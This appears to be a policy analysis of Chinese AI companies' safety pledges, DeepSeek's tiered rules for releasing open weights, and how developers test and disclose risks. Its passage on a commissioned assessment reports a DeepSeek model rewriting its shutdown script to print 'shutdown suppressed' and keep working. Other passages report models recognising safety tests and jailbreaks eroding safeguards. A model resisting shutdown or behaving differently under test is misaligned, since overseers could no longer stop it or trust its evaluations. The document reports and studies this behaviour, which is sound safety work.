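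The drafters probably left out thresholds deliberately, since they knew how Western companies used them. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

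The Seoul promise is also limited because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, which leaves room for exceptions like those Anthropic and OpenAI have made for cases where competitors press ahead.

The Seoul text doesn't define "severe risks" either, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. The British press release gives misuse by "bad actors" as an example, but the signatories are supposed to set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". Zhipu could consult the Chinese internet regulator and define mass political unrest as a severe risk without clearly departing from the text. The Seoul commitments are about catastrophes mainly because the leading signatories already understood safety that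 way.

### "Uncontrollable elements"

The sixth commitment in the Chinese pledge comes closest to mentioning loss of control. In it, the companies promise to assess risks in new applications such as agents and "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots. These risks include "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements".

The phrase "uncontrollable element" would cover both an agent that disables its shutdown script and a warehouse robot that swings its arm unpredictably because of a faulty sensor. It comes at the end of a list that begins with bias, so it doesn't look like a special warning about models that resist their developers.

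Controllability was also a theme in Chinese AI policy long before chatbots. New America's *Translation* (2019) shows that the AIIA's draft pledge of that year already contained the phrase 安全可控, "secure/safe and controllable". In late 2024, a think tank with close ties to China's security authorities used a similar phrase, "safe, reliable, and controllable", in an essay that Concordia AI says did not explicitly discuss loss of control. The wording of the 2024 commitments could therefore cover misalignment, but it is poor evidence that the signatories had misalignment in mind.

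The companies also promise only to study these elements and share what they find. A developer that discovered its agent sometimes evades its operators could publish the finding and still release the agent without breaking this promise.

### Singer's case for convergence

Singer bases his claim of a consensus on the two texts' shared promises about red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, and on their sometimes identical wording. He concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese pledge directly.

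This conclusion is quite convincing. For example, both texts promise to use AI to help solve great problems, the "world's greatest challenges" in the Seoul text and "the most pressing challenges faced by society" in the Chinese one. This isn't an obvious promise to put in a safety pledge, so two groups of drafters are unlikely to have thought of it independently.

However, the Chinese drafters could have borrowed the form of the Seoul commitments without giving priority to the same risks. Singer writes that both sets of companies promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text states that purpose. He acknowledges that the Chinese pledge lacks red lines and places more emphasis on data and infrastructure. These are large exceptions if the supposed consensus is about preventing catastrophes.

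Singer also argued that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before it joins an international one. In 2023, for instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks. He expected that, if the pledge followed this pattern, more Chinese companies would soon join the Seoul commitments. Two did so ten days after his article appeared, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not joined nine months later.

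Singer's other precedent is less helpful to his case. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups prepared an earlier industry pledge, which he says laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is good evidence that the Alliance's pledges can become law, but those rules were largely meant to control content, so they don't suggest that a law based on the 2024 commitments would address catastrophes.

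### Colville's objection

In a China Media Project article replying to Singer, Colville points out that ten of the signatories helped draft China's content standard. Work on the standard had begun by February 2024, so he argues that all the signatories must have known about it by December, and that it is probably a fair guide to what "safety" means in their pledge. He reads the pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

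He is very likely right about what the companies knew. He also has a good point about red-teaming, which both documents require. The pledge does not list the threats red-teamers must look for, so a company could present the content tests it already needs for filing as its red-teaming. An outsider who had Anthropic's tests in mind would then badly misunderstand the promise.

The companies may not have used "safety" in the same sense throughout the pledge. Its text doesn't mention core socialist values, public opinion or forbidden subjects. In the Chinese version, the phrase "unlawfully outputs" (非法输出) applies to trade secrets, private data and documents that users have uploaded, not to these topics. The pledge also comes from the industry ministry's side of the state, whereas the standard comes from the internet regulator's.

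It is also hard to infer what a company means by AI safety from the other documents it has worked on. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments, so by the same reasoning they should mean the prevention of severe risks. Yet Zhipu's model is one of those that failed to recommend any Uyghur cultural programmes when Colville asked. The company evidently works with more than one idea of safety and chooses between them according to the situation.

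Colville could reply that the pledge had no need to mention politics. Chinese law already requires content tests for public chatbots, and companies have little reason to volunteer for what they must do anyway. The omission therefore doesn't show that political control had become less important to the companies or the government. But it does make it hard to claim that political security is the pledge's main subject.

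CAICT's 2026 report gives Colville some further support. CAICT describes the AIIA's benchmark as a "content safety" effort that helps companies stay within legal limits. For tests of dangerous capabilities, its examples are METR and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The organisers of the Chinese pledge thus presented capability thresholds mainly as the work of Western organisations, even though their own benchmark was expanding into frontier risks.

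Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, goes beyond Colville's argument about wording and describes a wider strategy in which the Party seeks consensus abroad but demands its own methods at home. Singer looks at similar behaviour but takes China's domestic versions as a step towards international rules, while *China Chatbot 26* predicts that the domestic methods will remain. The companies' actions after signing are the best evidence of which view is right.

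Most of the text of China's commitments concerns reliable products, clean data and secure infrastructure. These subjects are closer to the technical risks in China's official safety framework than to political censorship or catastrophe prevention. Singer and Colville both pay too little attention to this more ordinary meaning of *anquan*.

### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the pledge, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying it out. According to CAICT, they described 43 practices. That is an average of fewer than three per company for six commitments, although some practices may have covered several commitments.

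CAICT lists the subjects as safety team structure, risk management plans, safety risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. These follow the pledge closely. The inclusion of baselines is encouraging because it shows that at least some companies had tried to define them, though it doesn't show whether any of the baselines would stop a release.

The same report describes safety work by several of the signatories, though not necessarily work they had included in their July disclosures:

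- China Mobile issued internal guidelines on risks in its AI infrastructure and services.
- Tencent developed a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software components for security flaws.
- iFlytek audited the code of its training platform and looked for ways to gain unauthorised access.
- Ant Group built a detector for AI-generated face swaps in financial fraud, which was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets.
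- Alibaba set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

Most of this work is cybersecurity or customer protection, and content is only one item among several. None of the examples involves testing how much a model could help someone make a weapon or whether it would resist being shut down.

CAICT recommends looking for models that appear to obey the rules while secretly breaking them, and it describes ways of detecting hidden abilities in chemistry and biology. It therefore counts misalignment as part of safety, but the examples of this research in its report come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other Western organisations, and none come from Chinese companies.

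The disclosures are also self-reported. In January 2026, CAICT still described independent checks as a future task. It proposed using outside partners and controlled test environments to check whether the disclosures were true and the measures worked.

### The expanded pledge of 2025

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented the expanded pledge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They issued it through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*, but the English title now uses "Security and Safety".

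The first five commitments are almost the same as before. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills. The sixth now includes a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". This is a step towards the Western concern with catastrophic misuse, although the text doesn't name any weapons. Speakers at the conference were more direct. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, warned that AI might escape control by repeatedly improving itself.

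Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the new version puts slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. This is true of misuse, where the pledge moved closer to the Western texts. But the revision also removed the passage on agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which was the pledge's only direct reference to control. The new version still has no thresholds, which is surprising because CnAISDA's own founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

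Elmgren and colleagues also found it significant that DeepSeek was absent from what they call the second round of commitments, but its absence may have a simpler explanation. The text presents the members of CnAISDA as its authors, and the network's founding members were all research institutions or think tanks. CAICT said it would next put the new version into practice with the companies that had signed the pledge, through further disclosures and tests. If the document was mainly a plan for this later work, a company's absence in July is weak evidence that it was unwilling to take part.

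The Seoul signatories have not all kept their promises either. They were supposed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues described global compliance as patchy and wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented, the same rating it gave OpenAI. Zhipu may have published a framework between the two assessments, or the two groups may have disagreed about what counts as one. If Elmgren and colleagues were right in October, Zhipu was at least eight months late.

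## Release rules for dangerous capabilities at Chinese developers

The AI Safety Commitments of 2024 did not require any Chinese company to hold back a dangerous model. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of the signatories, published its own conditions for offering a model online or letting people download its weights. The conditions are based partly on a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, had written for the whole industry.

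### Red lines and yellow lines

The laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for other developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework's red lines mark unacceptable levels of risk, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is getting close to one. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or further development.

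One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To check for this, a developer tests the model on question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research. These tests measure what the model knows rather than what people could do with it, so someone still has to judge what score would be too high.

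The idea of a yellow line predates the framework. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented it as complementing and extending schemes such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model below the line would need only basic tests, while a more capable one would need stricter checks.

Shanghai AI Lab tested existing models for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and could not rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A warning that may apply to most models doesn't help a developer much in deciding which one to hold back. Zhou Bowen, who now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, co-wrote the laboratory's February 2026 update of the report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so the framework's ideas have a plausible route into official standards.

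The current version of the framework, 2.0, has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A developer reaches a decision in six stages. It identifies how its model could cause serious harm, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results and reduces the risk. In the last stage, governance, it decides who in the company is responsible and what to tell outsiders.

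Many of these steps assume that the developer keeps control of the model. A company that hosts its model can restrict access, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for other people's copies. Concordia AI and Zhipu AI therefore developed a companion framework for open weights, which Tse and colleagues set out. It would have developers set lower warning levels for open weights than for a hosted service.

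They estimate the danger from four factors: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. A model that finds software flaws would be less dangerous, for example, if hospitals and banks repaired their systems quickly. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying such a model takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

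### What DeepSeek assesses

DeepSeek's policy summary is 12 pages long and refers to the red-line categories of version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves autonomously

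The list does not include forbidden political content or ordinary errors. DeepSeek's public chatbot still has to satisfy the internet regulator's content rules, but safety in this policy means something much closer to what it means at the leading Western developers.

DeepSeek also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives the policy's example of deception, in which a model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to is a different case from one that does so readily. The risk also depends on the resources a model can use and where people deploy it.

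The company therefore tests the model's capabilities, its propensities, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, if a model can switch off the software that monitors it, a capability test would reveal that skill. A propensity test would show whether the model uses it when monitoring interferes with a task, and a safeguard test would show whether the safeguards prevent this.

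A model's propensity for harmful behavior matters most for loss of control. When a criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, the intent comes from the criminal, and the model's tendency to refuse helps only until someone finds a way around it.

DeepSeek then combines the test results with a model of how each harm could happen. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek records the harm's severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The marginal contribution is what this release would add to existing dangers, and the cumulative contribution presumably accounts for how several releases add up.

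### Where the four risks come from

DeepSeek's list closely resembles the four risks that signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must always identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). It differs only by leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons.

DeepSeek also uses the EU's term "systemic risk" (系统性风险), as a synonym for "frontier risk", according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) adds that DeepSeek traces these risks to its models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The EU's AI Act likewise defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. The distinction between capability and propensity also has a European parallel, since signatories of the Code must consider both.

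These parallels make European influence likely but do not prove it. DeepSeek's policy refers to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, and DeepSeek could have found the same four subjects there. Tse and colleagues list them in DeepSeek's order, whereas the Code lists weapons first and loss of control second.

The influence of Concordia AI and its partners on DeepSeek's policy is much easier to show. In a framework published in November 2026, shortly before DeepSeek's policy, Tse and colleagues write that open weights accelerate research, drive economic innovation, increase transparency, keep data under local governance and complement closed systems with customisable defences. DeepSeek lists the same five benefits in the same order, and both texts end with less dependence on any single point of failure. DeepSeek probably adapted the framework's wording, unless both worked from a common draft.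 European ideas may have reached DeepSeek by the same route.

Not all frontier developers choose these four risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks as the Code and also refers to systemic risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only three areas and leaves out manipulation. DeepSeek's choice of risks is closer to the European list than Meta's is.

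### Separate approval for services and weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and through an API that other companies' software can use. It also publishes the weights for download, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. The online service and the publication of the weights need separate approvals, so a model can be safe enough for DeepSeek to run on its own servers but too dangerous to publish.

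The filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with a downloaded model, so DeepSeek must run tests without them in all four risk areas before publishing any model. Suppose testers send a new model 200 requests for help with a cyberattack. The model gives useful help with 4 on the website, where filters block most of the requests, and with 90 when the filters are off. DeepSeek could reasonably approve the online service and refuse to publish the weights.

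A test of DeepSeek's model without its filters would understate the danger if DeepSeek didn't also try to train out the model's refusals. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which such training enabled dangerous uses. They add that even further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

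Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. DeepSeek still tests for loss of control, which seems wise because Concordia AI had just found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite a shutdown script more often without the provider's filters.

DeepSeek has three layers of safeguards. It filters the training data and trains the model to behave safely, it adds filters around the hosted service, and it takes further steps when it publishes weights, including a model card, a public description of the model, and terms of use that cover the four kinds of harm. After a release, the company follows public reports and research about the model and accepts reports of problems.

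Only safety training and data filtering change the model that people download. Terms of use may deter businesses, but criminals can ignore them, and the standard MIT licence doesn't restrict use anyway.

### The three tiers

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with rival open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer through controlled services. It makes this comparison separately for each risk area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model's overall ranking doesn't decide its tier.

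| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
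| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

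To illustrate the comparison, suppose DeepSeek has a new model and a test for each of the four risks. A higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |

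The new model is better at manipulating people than any rival, and DeepSeek can't publish the weights without also releasing that ability. The company therefore has to meet the L3 conditions or retrain the model to make it less manipulative. A rule based on averages would put the model in L2, because its average is about 56, far below the frontier's 72.5.

The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release. This helps because a team that has worked towards a launch date has a reason to read the results optimistically. However, the product and model teams have seats on the committee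 that makes the decision.

### A baseline that moves

A model's tier depends on how it compares with its rivals, so a model that scores 75 on the cyberattack test, for example, could move to a lower tier without changing if its rivals improve.

| Date | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier model | Tier of a model that scores 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 55 | 75 | L3 |
| July 2027 | 70 | 85 | L2 |
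| January 2028 | 80 | 95 | L1 |

In January 2028 the model is as skilled at hacking as it was a year earlier, but DeepSeek could publish it under its ordinary procedure.

This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model that scores 75 protects hardly anybody if hackers can already download one that scores 80. But if developers keep publishing models that are each slightly better than the last, after ten releases anyone can download a very dangerous model, even though no single release made much difference.

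DeepSeek's own L1 releases can't cause this drift, because an L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model and so doesn't raise the baseline. Only an L2 or L3 release can raise it, and DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis before either.

A red line depends on the harm a model could do, regardless of what rival models can do. Suppose that DeepSeek's experts put the red line for cyberattacks at a score of about 90 and want a margin of 10 points. If the frontier is at 80 and a new model scores 84, the model is in L3 and only 6 points below the red line. That is within the margin, so DeepSeek is not allowed to publish the weights.

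This protection weakens as rivals' models improve. If the frontier rises to 95, the same model falls to L2. DeepSeek still has to do the analysis and get the committee's approval, but only L3 explicitly requires a documented margin. If another company then publishes weights that score 92, DeepSeek's model falls to L1. A DeepSeek model that scored 91 would also fall to L1, even though it would be past the red line.

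At that point, the L1 safety assessment is the main remaining check. DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, so its evaluators could still refuse the release. Recording the cumulative contribution might help them notice the drift. But they would have to act without the red-line analysis and committee approval that the higher tiers require. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed capability level.

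Western developers mostly define their thresholds in absolute terms. OpenAI's baseline, for example, is what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and it doesn't rise when a competitor releases a new model.

However, Western policies also judge some risks relative to what is already available. Meta's 2025 framework asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. The *Safety Security Framework* on the website of METR (2025) includes a duty to protect unreleased weights, but only for models at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market. Closely guarding the weights of a weaker model would achieve little, because a thief could download a better one for free.

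Anthropic and OpenAI also allow themselves exceptions when competitors go ahead without comparable safeguards. An absolute threshold stays fixed, but a company may be tempted to abandon it after rivals have crossed it. DeepSeek's rule accounts for that competitive pressure from the start. This makes the rule easier to follow, but the least careful developer of open-weight models can lower the requirements for DeepSeek's next model.

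### Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above the previous model's 33%.

Removing the obvious material evidently helps, but it did not make Kimi K3.1 Pro weak at hacking. The model gained 48 percentage points on its predecessor, about a sixth less than the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot has strong commercial reasons to improve.

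This method has the advantage of also working on downloaded copies. Moonshot published the weights in November, so people can run the model themselves without any filters. They can still train the missing knowledge back in, although this takes more effort than writing a clever prompt.

Moonshot's removal of the material could even place a DeepSeek model in a higher tier, with stricter requirements. On the day DeepSeek published its policy, Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on a general index of capability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If Kimi was also the best open-weight model at hacking, and DeepSeek used the same test, a DeepSeek model that scored 85% would be at least L2. The same model would have been L1 if Moonshot had left the material in, because Kimi would then have scored 90.5%.

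The measures CAICT describes at Alibaba and Tencent are narrower and mainly concern software security and legal compliance. They do not show whether either company would withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Alibaba's choice also matters to DeepSeek, because a stronger open-weight model from Alibaba would raise DeepSeek's baseline.

### What DeepSeek decides for itself

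DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. An outsider with all of a model's test scores might still be unable to tell whether DeepSeek should release it, because the company chooses the tests, the rival models and the size of the safety margin. 程 describes measuring that margin as an unsolved problem across the industry.

Some Western policies are more exact. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a limit, apparently from xAI's policy, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses. A low answer rate would give little reassurance about an open-weight model, because people can train it to stop refusing. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek would need a numerical limit on what a model can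 do after someone has removed its safeguards.

Exact limits are rare elsewhere too. METR (2025) compared company policies and noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that companies across the industry still lacked measurable thresholds and clear rules for when to add safeguards.

DeepSeek promises that every model card will confirm that the company has assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas and summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators. The card must also give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. This is more than the 2024 pledge required. But DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, and that margin determines whether the model can be released. Publishing a detailed analysis could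 help attackers, but DeepSeek could still show all of it to an independent evaluator and publish the evaluator's verdict. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticised companies in general for a lack of transparency about how they expect harm to occur.

The tiers also apply only when DeepSeek wants to release a model. Under the Shanghai framework, a red line can also restrict further development, which matters if a model is dangerous while still inside the company. Some American companies have recently slowed training. According to 刘, for example, Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

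DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework, and no outside body enforces it. The company's ethics committee can invite outside experts but does not have to follow their advice. Liu doubts whether companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found independent oversight lacking throughout the industry, and Western companies also make the final decisions under their own frameworks. In California, though, a large frontier developer must now follow the framework it publishes. The institute's reviewers credited Chinese companies with stronger basic accountability in some areas, because China has binding rules on content labels and incident reports.

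*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government has not decided how far to restrict open weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. In October, a proposal for new export controls caused concern that Beijing might cut off foreign users. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a signal that the government could stop the flow of open models if it wanted to. Export controls could keep some dangerous weights out of circulation, but officials could equally use them to protect a technological lead. A ban on exports would not by itself make a developer test for any of DeepSeek's four risks.

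## What developers test and disclose, and why they differ

DeepSeek now promises to summarise its safety findings whenever it releases a model. Until recently, Chinese developers rarely published such results. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety results for 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found them for 31.

### The SemiAnalysis count

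The nine companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu AI. The models came out between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究公司称中国AI开发商只为一小部分模型公布安全测试结果* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted only specific results it could match to a particular model, on subjects such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks or privacy. It did not count general statements that a model had gone through safety training.

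The 31 models with results make up 3.6% of the total. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes them as models that came with a published safety report, but only nine, or 1.1% of all models, had results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the companies behind the remaining 13 had presumably published something too vague to count.

This definition of disclosure does not favour the Western meaning of safety, because a Chinese company could have got credit for publishing a score on harmful output, which regulators already require it to measure.

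Small variants probably do inflate the total. The nine companies averaged about 95 models each in less than six years, far more than the number of major models any of them has launched. Developers often release one model in several sizes, and they may test only the largest. If only one in ten of the 857 was a distinct major model, there would be about 86 major models. If each of the 31 results belonged to a different one, 36% of them would have results, and about 10% would have had them by launch day. The share for major models could therefore be several times higher than 3.6%, but disclosure at launch would still be unusual.

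SemiAnalysis reported that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests of a frontier text model covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This was soon out of date because, according to Thorbecke, Tencent had by 1 December published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

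SemiAnalysis did not count American models in the same way, so its figures can't show how much more Western developers disclose. Lianhe Zaobao notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their main frontier models. These companies are clearly ahead on flagship models, but counting every minor release would lower their percentages too.

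China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) points out that companies that publish no results may still have tested privately. Many must have done so, because a public chatbot needs to pass content tests before filing, and the company sends the results to the regulator, not to the public.

Some evidence also points to private testing for more severe risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models but that most published results are anonymous.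 SemiAnalysis therefore could not have matched the anonymous results to models.

### A DeepSeek model and its shutdown script

The most detailed public evidence about a Chinese model's behaviour comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and did not let DeepSeek review or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, without access to its internal workings, and compared it with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

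In the shutdown test, the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it finished its task. It rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails (the filters a provider puts around a model) and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and continued working.

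Concordia AI posted this assessment on its website on 26 November 2026, which is a better date than the 25 November that Faisal gives. Some of the confusion about the date may come from a similar Reuters story of 27 October, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), which seems to concern a different tester, Fangcun AI. According to AsiaOne's copy, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. If the two groups did work separately, the October result makes Concordia AI's finding more credible.

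Concordia AI advises caution about the percentages because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. According to Faisal, 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs showed signs of this. If that figure and the 40% refer to the same runs, the model showed signs of recognising the test in at least half of the runs in which it resisted.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, it is hard to say which way this biases the result. The model might behave well in order to pass, so the real rate of resistance would be higher. It might also treat the situation as a puzzle in which disabling a script harms nobody, so the real rate would be lower. In either case, 40% is not the chance that the model would resist being switched off during ordinary work.

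The shutdown test measures safety in the sense of human control. A model could fail it and still answer every political question as the internet regulator wants. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, so its resistance to shutdown is probably more a warning about later models than a present danger.

Other parts of the assessment concern misuse. Attackers who kept adapting their jailbreaks reduced the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests. In all five areas tested, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight model. Under DeepSeek's later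 policy, such a model would be in the lowest tier, L1.

### Models that recognise tests

The problem Concordia AI had with test recognition had already been reported elsewhere. In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. The laboratory tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu using an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were among the models that could recognise a test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

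For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on test recognition. Neo Research attributed the rise in the Chinese models' scores to general improvements in capability. If this is right, every developer will face this problem as its models improve, however it defines safety.

Neo Research measured whether tests for misalignment can be trusted, not how misaligned the models are. A test of whether a model accepts shutdown, for example, is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it believes the situation is real. This problem affects content tests less, because a chatbot that recognises political questions in a test will probably also recognise them when a user asks them. Its test answers are therefore a fair guide to its answers in use.

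### The American government's evaluation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

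These results on misuse and security show how easily attackers could direct the model, but not how much damage it could help them do. CAISI answers to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI companies to win customers abroad, so CAISI had a motive to present a Chinese competitor unfavourably. However, the assessment DeepSeek commissioned a year later also found that jailbreaks greatly weakened a newer model's safeguards.

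CAISI also tested political content and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The American and Chinese governments both regarded political answers as a matter of safety or security, but the American government faulted answers that a Chinese content tester might have approved.

### Four explanations and their predictions

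At least four reasons could explain why Chinese developers have tested less for catastrophic risks than the leading Western companies, or published less about them. Each leads to a different prediction about when companies act.

| Explanation | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | Developers test what the law requires and change when the law changes |
| Distance from the frontier | Developers start testing for catastrophic risks when their models come close to posing them |
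| Cost of disclosure | Developers test privately and publish once it becomes cheaper or more useful to do so |
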